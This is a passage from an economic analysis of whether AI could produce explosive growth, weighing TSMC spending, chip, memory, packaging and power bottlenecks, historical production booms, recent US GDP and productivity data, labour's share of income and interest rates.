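Spending is the clearest break with the past. TSMC invested about $30 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By July 2026, its budget for that year had reached $60–64 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Part of that increase buys no extra output, because each unit of capacity costs substantially more for TSMC's newest chips than for the previous generation.

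Robot growth has not sped up in this way. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, only 3 percent more than in 2021, so the stock is growing more slowly than it did a few years ago. Electricity demand grew faster in 2024, but still at an ordinary rate. Unlike AI hardware, most of the hardware that a self-reproducing economy would need is not growing faster than its past trend.

### More chips and better chips

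Epoch AI's quarterly estimates can be used to separate the number of chips from the power of each one. The next table gives totals from Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's AI chips.

| Third quarter of | Chips sold | Computing power in H100-equivalents | Power of the average chip (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
| 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |

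In the first year, computing power grew 4.6-fold but the number of chips grew only 1.8-fold. Most of the growth in computing power came from the H100 replacing an older model. In the second year, computing power grew 2.4-fold and the number of chips 2.7-fold. The average chip became slightly weaker because a quarter of those sold were H20s, a slower model that Nvidia designed to sell in China under American export rules.

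Growth in computing power therefore slowed while hardware scaling sped up. Epoch AI infers these sales from revenue, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a 2.7-fold rise in the number of chips is too large for prices to explain. For at least this one product, makers have increased the number of machines much faster than the familiar rates Vinding expects.

### Taking a larger share and making more

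AI companies can get more chips if factories make more or if other buyers get fewer. TSMC's accounts show both happening. Its "high-performance computing" category, which includes AI chips and other powerful processors, brought in 36 percent of its revenue in 2020, according to SemiAnalysis. That share rose from 57 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 68 percent a year later (Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*). Over the same year, TSMC's total revenue grew 41 percent in dollars (UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026)).

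TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing grew by 68 percent, because TSMC's total revenue grew by 41 percent and high-performance computing's share of it rose from 57 to 68 percent (1.41 × 68/57 = 1.68). About two-thirds of the growth came from TSMC's overall expansion and a third from the larger share. Revenue from the rest of TSMC's business grew by only about 5 percent. The quantity of chips probably grew more slowly than revenue, because higher prices can also raise revenue, and TSMC's gross margin widened from 59.5 to 66.4 percent over the year.

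Revenue from AI chips can grow faster than a chipmaker's total revenue only until AI chips account for all of it. In January 2026, TSMC said that AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, had brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. It expected this revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year between 2024 and 2029, and total revenue to grow by about 25 percent a year. If AI accelerators start at 18 percent of revenue and their revenue grows by 57 percent a year, their share grows by a factor of 1.57 ÷ 1.25, or about 1.26, each year. It would reach 45 percent in 2029 and, if the same rates continued, 100 percent seven and a half years after 2025. After that, revenue from AI accelerators could grow only as fast as TSMC's total revenue, at 25 percent a year.

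AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, the computing power that TSMC's AI customers buy would double each year until the ceiling and then grow by about 60 percent a year.

The same arithmetic applies to the leading AI companies' share of computing power and to AI's share of world investment. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI considers a case in which theirs quadruples each year while the world's total triples. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of world output. If total investment is a quarter of world output, AI already accounts for about 4 percent of that investment.

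| Growing share | Starting share | Growth of the part and of the whole | Years to reach half | Years to reach all | Growth left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators in TSMC's revenue | 18% | 57% and 25% | 4.5 | 7.5 | 25% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic in AI computing power | 20% | 4-fold and 3-fold | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3-fold |
| AI in world investment | 4% | 70% and 3% | 5.0 | 6.4 | 3% |

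None of these shares will reach 100 percent, so growth would slow earlier and more gradually. The bottom row matters most, because its ceiling can rise only with the world economy. Epoch AI calculates that once two leading companies could not increase their share any further, keeping up fourfold growth would require the world's AI capital spending to more than double every year. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

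TSMC is growing faster than it forecast in January. In October it expected total revenue to rise by 44 percent in 2026 and left its investment budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Faster growth in total revenue delays the ceiling, but TSMC also said in July that AI revenue was growing faster than forecast, which brings the ceiling closer.

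AI chips already use most of the world's supply of some components, so AI can get much more of them only if production grows. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic, the silicon that does the calculations (Epoch AI). TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, taking the midpoints of outside estimates. This growth, 2.6-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the second, is good evidence that a small, specialised industry can expand at explosive rates when buyers will pay for it.

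Advanced logic is approaching the same limit. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027. After that, giving AI all the remaining wafers would increase its supply by only 16 percent. Moving some phone wafers to AI in the meantime wouldn't help much. Using 25 percent of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, fewer than the number of AI chips Nvidia sold in a single quarter of 2024.

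### Factories and their machines

TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chips, build the capacity to make them and reach high output. Making more of an existing chip is quicker. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, due to start mass production in the first half of 2028. The company may have begun preparing before the announcement, but the difference in timing helps explain why growth from making more machines can outpace improvement in each machine for a few years.

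Chiam and colleagues say the immediate obstacle is a lack of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that must be built before equipment can be installed. They expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. Until the new halls are ready, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and moving some steps to factories with spare room. It is also building and equipping around 20 factories at once, compared with four or five under construction in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

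Each leading-edge factory needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Epoch AI estimates that chipmaking equipment, most of it ASML's, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver, and that a major upgrade of an existing factory takes about two years. TSMC says it foresees no shortage of tools because it plans with its suppliers well in advance, but that mainly covers the expansion it has planned. A sudden decision to build several times as much could still cause a shortage, because ASML and the firms that make its lenses and lasers would have to expand too.

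### Packaging and memory

Packaging joins the logic and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring so data can move between them quickly. It was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory then became scarcer. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing and logic had become the main constraint. But in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the supply of packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth.

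This sequence supports part of each side's case. Production of AI chips kept growing through every shortage because firms expanded output of whatever was scarce. But easing one shortage soon exposed another, and packaging ran short again after its shortage had eased, as one would expect from Vinding's picture of many bottlenecks.

High-bandwidth memory is now the largest cost in an AI chip. Its share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds at the end of 2025, partly because newer chips carry more of it. World sales almost doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) describes this memory as "becoming a binding constraint", and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including the lithography machines.

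Some of the growth in this memory again comes from taking a larger share of existing production. High-bandwidth memory is made in the same factories as the ordinary memory in phones and computers, but needs about three times as much wafer area per bit. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if sales of consumer devices fell by a quarter, the ordinary memory freed up would equal nearly 80 percent of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory, measured in bits. Because of the difference in wafer area, the same wafers would supply only about a quarter of that demand, and the rest would have to come from new factories.

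### Power plants and grid connections

Electricity has so far limited growth less than chips have. Wei has said that the shortage is of chips, Stratechery reports, and TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, builders can take a large data centre from empty land to operation in under two years, and the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

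Power plants and grid connections take longer. The largest American power plants have typically taken two to six years to build. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 started operating nearly five years after its developer requested a grid connection, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. Companies can avoid some of the wait by building generators next to the data centre, but they then have to compete for turbines.

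AI also has less and less room to grow by taking a larger share of existing power. It draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as the state of New York. At 30 gigawatts, it would be using just under 1 percent of the world's average electricity supply. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and chips do a third more work per watt each year, AI's electricity use grows about 2.5-fold a year. With total supply growing by 4 percent a year, AI would take a tenth of the world's electricity in about three years and half of it in less than five. Either computing power will grow more slowly by then or the world will be adding power plants much faster than it does now.

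### Investors who commit in stages

Investors could in principle pay for all these things at once, but they don't know what return they will get. Epoch AI expects them to raise spending in steps, checking what each step earns before deciding on the next. Larger steps take longer, because they require new buildings, power plants and eventually chip factories.

| AI company's investment | What it has to wait for | Typical wait |
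|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

If investors multiply their spending by ten at each step and wait for the results before taking the next, spending grows tenfold a year when a step takes one year, 3.2-fold a year when it takes two, and 1.6-fold a year when it takes five. This slowdown comes from the size of the steps and investors' caution in waiting for results, not from any single shortage.

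Waits can be shorter than those in the table. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors also place new orders before old ones have paid off, and the $60–64 billion that TSMC is spending this year depends on demand several years ahead. But by Wei's account, TSMC is still cautious. He believes each customer's forecast is honest but does not believe they can all be right, so TSMC builds to its own lower estimate.

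The large cloud companies were on course to spend more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Once they do, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings to cover the difference. Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but Cunningham and colleagues list capital, electricity and economic growth among the things that may eventually slow the growth of computing power.

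### Whether leading-edge chips would hold back an automated economy

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double in one to three years, and he doesn't treat chipmaking as a special difficulty. On his fastest-growing path, data centres take only half a percent of output, so the economy could afford to pay several times the normal price for them. Suppose chip factories took four years to build, and the average dollar was spent two years before they produced anything. At a growth rate of 0.56 a year, the effective cost would be about three times as high by his formula for delays, but data centres would still take only about 1.5 percent of output.

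An automated economy might also not need the best chips. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes with 7-nanometre technology and without extreme ultraviolet machines, has 32% of the computing power of an H100 and uses 400 watts instead of 700. Replacing one H100 therefore takes about three A100s and 1.8 times the electricity. At Epoch AI's prices, those A100s cost about $38,000, compared with $25,000 for the H100. The extra expense would be significant, but it would affect a small part of the economy.

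Those who expect a bottleneck doubt that more spending can make up for long construction times in such a complicated industry. If output doubled every year and a factory took four years to build, chipmakers would need 15 times their present capacity under construction at any moment. They would also need enough engineers, pure chemicals and specialised machines, many of which come from a handful of firms. A planner could manage this at a steady growth rate by ordering everything early, but in the first years after automation nobody would have placed those orders in time.

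How much this matters depends on how many chips it takes to replace a worker. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, twice Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and it can run all week. By that measure, it could do the mental work of nearly nine full-time workers. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 could do the mental work of about 175 million workers, slightly more than the American workforce. Matching the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion would take some 20 times as many chips, which chipmakers would produce in two and a half years if production kept growing at today's rate.

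Now suppose AI needs 100 times as much computing power per worker, which is within Carlsmith's range. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could then replace fewer than two million workers. Matching the world's workforce would take over six years at today's growth rate, or 34 years at 25 percent a year. Leading-edge chips would be a serious bottleneck, and better software would be the quickest way around it. Present AI systems can't do most of what workers do, however many chips they run on, so nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth. The sceptics have the better argument about the first few years of an automated economy, and Binder's side has the better one once that economy matures.

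### The fastest expansions of the past

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. They did this without robots, so production of one kind of complicated hardware can grow explosively with human workers. But the growth depended mostly on giving the military a larger share of the economy. Military spending rose from about 2 percent of American output to about 40 percent, while total output grew 1.8-fold. Carmakers stopped making cars for civilians and switched their plants to war production. Even with millions of unemployed people to hire, the economy as a whole never grew by as much as 20 percent in a year, and by 1944 aircraft production was growing by only 12 percent.

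Solar power grew more slowly than wartime aircraft production, but for much longer. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, world solar capacity rose from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 1,860 in 2024, which is growth of just over 30 percent a year. Falling prices kept attracting buyers, and solar panels are simple enough for new factories to copy. Total electricity generation grew by less than 3 percent a year over the same period, so solar, like wartime aircraft, grew much faster than the larger system it was part of.

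AI chips fit this pattern so far. They are growing faster than either example, but from a small base, and the wider economy is not growing explosively.

The number of humanoid robots would have to at least triple every year, a record growth rate, to get from fewer than 100,000 in early 2025 to the 75 million in Epoch AI's extrapolation for 2031. Materials would not prevent this growth. At 60 kilograms each, 75 million robots would weigh 4.5 million tonnes, about 3 percent of the weight of the roughly 90 million vehicles that carmakers build each year. Carmakers could convert some of their plants to make robots, as they converted plants to war production in the 1940s. The makers of motors, gears and sensors would have to expand at the same pace as robot production.

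The weak point of the extrapolation is demand. The American government bought every aircraft that factories could finish, and solar panels produce useful electricity as soon as they are connected, but humanoid robots can't yet do enough useful work for firms to want millions of them. The extrapolation shows what factories might be able to produce if the robots became good enough, but it is poor evidence that the robots will sell.

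### Old forecasts of a slowdown

Between 2012 and 2018, the computing power used in the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University calculated in *AI and Compute* (2022) that if this continued, a single training run would cost more than US GDP before the end of the decade. They concluded that the trend could last at most a few more years and might already be slowing.

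They were right about the trend. The computing power used in the largest training runs has since grown four- to fivefold a year, though outsiders have little data after early 2025. Over five years, annual growth of 11.5-fold would have multiplied computing power about 200,000 times, while 4.5-fold growth multiplies it about 1,800 times. But computing power kept driving AI progress, and anyone who read their paper as predicting that this would soon stop was wrong. Spending had much more room to rise than the size of the industry in 2022 suggested.

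In 2023 Vinding expected growth in AI computing power to slow within a few years. By one measure it has slowed, with quarterly additions growing about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since. However, 2023 was exceptional, and 2.5-fold growth is still slightly faster than Nvidia's longer-run trend of 2.3-fold. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

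In 2025, Epoch AI forecast a slowdown based on the lead times in the table above. It estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year of delay, which would push the date when one company has a trillion dollars' worth of computing from about 2030 to about 2035. At the time, OpenAI's spending on computing was growing 2.2-fold a year. That growth has since sped up, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The longest delays in the forecast apply when a single company invests hundreds of billions of dollars, which no AI company has yet done in one year.

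## What economic data show so far, and what each view predicts

Spending on AI hardware is now large enough to affect the growth of the whole American economy. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest pace in three years, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The economy grew by 1.1 percent during the quarter, which would come to 4.3 percent if that pace lasted a full year.

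The figure may change again. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.4 percent. Much of the upward revision since then came from revised software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). A separate measure that adds up incomes instead of spending gives 4.4 percent, so the economy very probably sped up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter. One fast quarter is still weak evidence of a change in the long-run rate, because growth was at least as fast in one quarter of 2023 and then slowed.

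### How much of the growth comes from AI investment

The national accounts have no category for AI, so economists add up spending on computers, software, data centres and power equipment. Their estimates differ mainly because much of the hardware is imported. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians count a purchase of servers as investment and then subtract the imported part. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported equipment, GDP rises by $25 million.

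Estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 ranged from zero to 92 percent, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). The highest estimate did not subtract imports. Federal Reserve economists who did subtract them found that AI added 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at a 2.1 percent rate, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the previous quarter, AI spending contributed 0.75 points before subtracting imports but only 0.14 afterwards. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) smooths out these swings by looking at a full year. In the year to the second quarter, AI-related investment made up 44 percent of growth before subtracting imports and 36 percent afterwards. Knightley rounds the lower figure down to a third because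 some of the computers and software have nothing to do with AI.

A third of the latest growth rate would be about 1.4 points, but that is a guess, since consumer spending also rose quickly in the third quarter. Imported AI equipment counts as investment and is also subtracted as an import, which only keeps foreign production out of the American total. Kommersant (2026) reports a calculation that these imports took about 1.5 points off third-quarter growth, and wrongly concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back.

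AI also raises growth indirectly, because people whose shares have gone up spend more. Knightley estimates this extra spending at 0.44 percent of GDP. It depends on share prices, which were falling by late November.

These figures don't measure what the new machines can produce. GDP rises when builders put up a data centre, whether or not its chips do useful work. The boost to growth also depends on how much investment rises, not on its level. If AI investment goes from 1 to 1.5 percent of output in a year, it adds half a percentage point to growth. If it then stays at 1.5 percent, it adds almost nothing, although the economy is still getting as many new data centres. The consultancy Capital Economics thinks spending could fall in 2028, and that a 10 percent drop would take about 0.1 percentage points off growth, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of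 economic growth* (2026).

So far the AI boom has partly replaced other investment. Business investment outside computing and software fell, compared with a year earlier, in each of the six quarters to early 2026. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at a 13.1 percent annual rate in the third quarter, and that builders in some regions can't find enough construction workers. These patterns are what one would expect if an industry grows by outbidding others for scarce workers and components. AI-related capital spending has risen by about 1.2 percent of GDP since early 2020, less than the 1.5 percent rise over the same stretch of the 1990s internet boom, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*.

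### Output per hour

If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output should rise much faster than hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these figures for American businesses outside farming.

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
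| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade, but only to its long-run average. The last figure predates the upward revision of GDP. It will rise to about 2.4 percent if the whole revision is to these businesses' output and reported hours don't change.

Between 2023 and 2025, growth in output per hour changed by more than a percentage point from one year to the next. That variation could easily hide a gain of a few tenths of a point from AI, but not one of 5 or 10 points. The figures are therefore good evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but they can't show whether AI has had a small effect or none.

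Manufacturing is the sector most relevant to hardware, and its output per hour in the United States rose by 0.4 percent in a year. Makers of durable goods, which include machinery and computers, did better. They produced 3.8 percent more, but about half of that increase came from extra hours of work. The American figures are a poor guide to chip factories, though, because most leading-edge chips are made in Taiwan.

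Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, look for AI's effect on productivity by comparing industries. Productivity has grown faster in finance, information and professional services, where AI can do more of the work, than in construction or hospitality. But this was also true before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. Experiments find that AI speeds up single tasks, but a programmer who writes code 10 percent faster doesn't make the firm 10 percent more productive if the code then waits for testing or approval. Soto and colleagues also point out that the gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment, so the absence of such gains from AI today is weak evidence about the 2030s.

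### Labour's share of income

Workers in the same businesses received 53.0 percent of the value of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy, was 49.6 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026).

The simplest models of automation predict that workers' share of income will fall, because the owners of machines collect income that workers used to earn. But most of the fall came too early for generative AI to explain it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the business measure stood at 66.2 percent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so at least 9 of the 13 points were lost before chatbots existed. McGeever, in *Can productivity boom lift US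 workers' record low share of GDP?*, lists weaker bargaining power and globalisation alongside technology as causes. From 1980 to 2025, output per hour rose by more than 90 percent and hourly pay by only 33 percent.

Labor's share of income has recently fallen faster than its long-run average of 0.2 points a year. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 2.1 percent and hourly pay, after inflation, by 1.0 percent, which implies that the share fell by roughly half a point. Automation could be part of the reason, but so could high profits in an investment boom. A stable share would also be hard to interpret, because in the weak-links models the share can hold steady even when machines do almost everything. Only a fall of several points a year, sustained for years, would be hard to explain without machines replacing workers.

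### Slow adoption

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The survey counts any firm that has used AI in the past two weeks, whether one person drafts emails with it or the firm has automated its accounts department. Soto and colleagues find that use within firms is still shallow. In Knightley's figures, AI was the reason employers gave most often for announced job cuts for five months running. Yet first-time claims for unemployment benefits are at a 57-year low, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026), so lay-offs across the economy remain rare.

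Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this gap between ability and use to last. They call AI transformative and think its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those abilities. In their view, a firm that buys an excellent model still has to reorganise its work around it, and regulators, courts and customers have to accept the result. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

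The data centre boom offers some support. CBS News reports that economists expect the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections to slow American data centre construction and raise its cost, because the buildings are unpopular. If voters can slow the building of data centres, they can presumably also slow the building of automated mines and steelworks.

The usual reply is that slow adoption delays fast growth but doesn't prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish research work that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from the work it actually does. Regulation or habit may keep AI from doing all the work it could, but the incentive to use it grows as it improves. New firms can also avoid the reorganisation that holds old ones back, and Binder estimates that even a small group of investors could start an automated sector.

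Whether this reply succeeds depends on the kind of delay. A one-off delay, such as the years a country needs to legalise driverless lorries, postpones fast growth without lowering its rate, whereas a delay in every round of building lowers the rate. Suppose permits and objections meant that each new plant, mine and power station came into use five years after investors paid for it. Applied to all capital, Binder's formula for delays would then give a growth rate of about 0.24 a year, instead of his emergency rate of 0.79. That is 27 percent annual growth, just below the explosive threshold even if nothing is consumed. Institutions could therefore prevent explosive growth, but only by repeatedly slowing construction in every country that might otherwise expand. Binder's point about rival countries makes that harder to sustain.

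### What economists expect

Forecasts for the next year or two mostly concern the investment boom. Oxford Economics expects American growth to stay above the average forecast in 2027 and to rely increasingly on capital spending, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026). Capital Economics doubts that the boom can last. It calculates that the leading AI companies would need $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s to justify this level of spending, and thinks they are very unlikely to reach that figure.

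Longer forecasts vary more, but the best-known ones are all far below 30 percent. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates of how much AI will add to annual total factor productivity growth over a decade. Daron Acemoglu estimates less than 0.1 percentage points, while Aghion and Simon Bunel, who question some of his empirical choices in their reply, estimate 0.7. After ten years, productivity would be 1 percent higher on the first estimate and 7 percent higher on the second. In their own January draft, Jones and Tonetti projected that output in 2040 would be only 4 percent above its old path. Moll and Imas's figure of 4 or 5 percent growth a year is well above all of these. Binder's much higher figures assume full automation, so they don't contradict any of the others.

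### What interest rates imply

Financial markets provide a forecast of a different kind. People who expected to be several times richer in ten years would have less reason to save today, and firms that expected explosive growth would want to borrow heavily to build. Both would push up long-term interest rates. In the model of saving that Binder uses,

real interest rate = ρ + η × growth rate of consumption.

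The real rate is the rate after inflation. With his η of 1.5, each extra point of expected growth raises it by 1.5 points.

Suppose investors expect consumption to grow by 2 percent a year for five years, then see some chance that it will grow by 30 percent a year for the next five. The table shows how much higher the ten-year interest rate would be than if they were sure of 2 percent growth throughout. The increase is less than proportional to the chance of faster growth, because extra money matters less to people if they become rich.

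| Chance of 30% growth after five years | Rise in the ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 6 points |
| 100% | 20 points |

The rate on ten-year American government bonds has risen by about one percentage point over the past year. The National Memo reports a common view that AI spending caused most of the rise, but suggests that investors may simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. Rising inflation makes that plausible. Even if the entire rise reflected hopes of explosive growth, it would imply only about a one-in-nine chance of such growth.

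The argument is fairly convincing evidence that investors as a group are not confident of explosive growth within a decade. They may still give it some chance, and they can be wrong. The argument also depends on consumption rising along with output. If countries reinvested most of what the machines made, consumption would grow more slowly at first and interest rates would rise less. Workers who feared losing their wages might even save more, which would push rates down.

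### Measures that would separate the positions

Today's figures fit all four positions, which differ mainly on what happens once machines can do much more than they do now. The payback time for robots could distinguish between them early, because buyers know it before anyone builds a factory. In the AK model, if 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth of 30 percent a year requires capital to earn back its cost in 1.4 years when people reinvest half of output, and in under nine months when they reinvest a quarter. The calculation has to include each robot's share of the factories and power stations needed to make and power it, and the payback time has to hold for varied work as well as for picking boxes in a warehouse.

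Total chip output is the other early test. Rapid growth in AI chips proves little while manufacturers are still shifting capacity to them from phone and computer chips. On TSMC's January forecast, that source of growth would run out by about 2033. If total chip output kept growing by tens of percent a year after that, it would be strong evidence against the first position.

Electricity would give a later signal, because power plants take years to build. Labour's share of income and output per hour would change later still, and more factors affect them. The entries below show what each position implies, but those for the second and third apply only once machines can do most of the relevant work.

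| Measure | Hardware keeps to past rates | Machines replace workers | Software and hardware research speed each other up | Remaining human tasks hold growth back | When the positions differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time robots take to pay for themselves | Shortens slowly, one task at a time | Under about 1.4 years for most physical work | Keeps shortening, and faster each year | Short for some tasks, but robots can't do the rest | **Soonest** |
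| Total chip output | Returns to its past growth once AI chips stop gaining share | Grows by tens of percent a year for many years | Better chips and software come first, and larger numbers later | Grows fast, then slows as skilled people run short | **Soonest** |
| Electricity supply | Grows by 2 to 4 percent a year | Doubles in about four years, then faster | Little change at first, then accelerates | Grows somewhat faster than now | Several years later |
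| Share of output reinvested | About a quarter | Could rise to half or more | Rises once AI raises returns outside computing | About a quarter | Several years later |
| Labour's share of income | Drifts down slowly | Falls by several points a year towards zero | Falls quickly only if machines also take over physical work | Stable, and may eventually rise | Late, and with other possible causes |
| Growth in output per hour | About 2 percent a year | Above 10 percent a year | Near 2 percent at first, then rises without settling | A few percent for some decades, then slower | Late, unless the change is very large |
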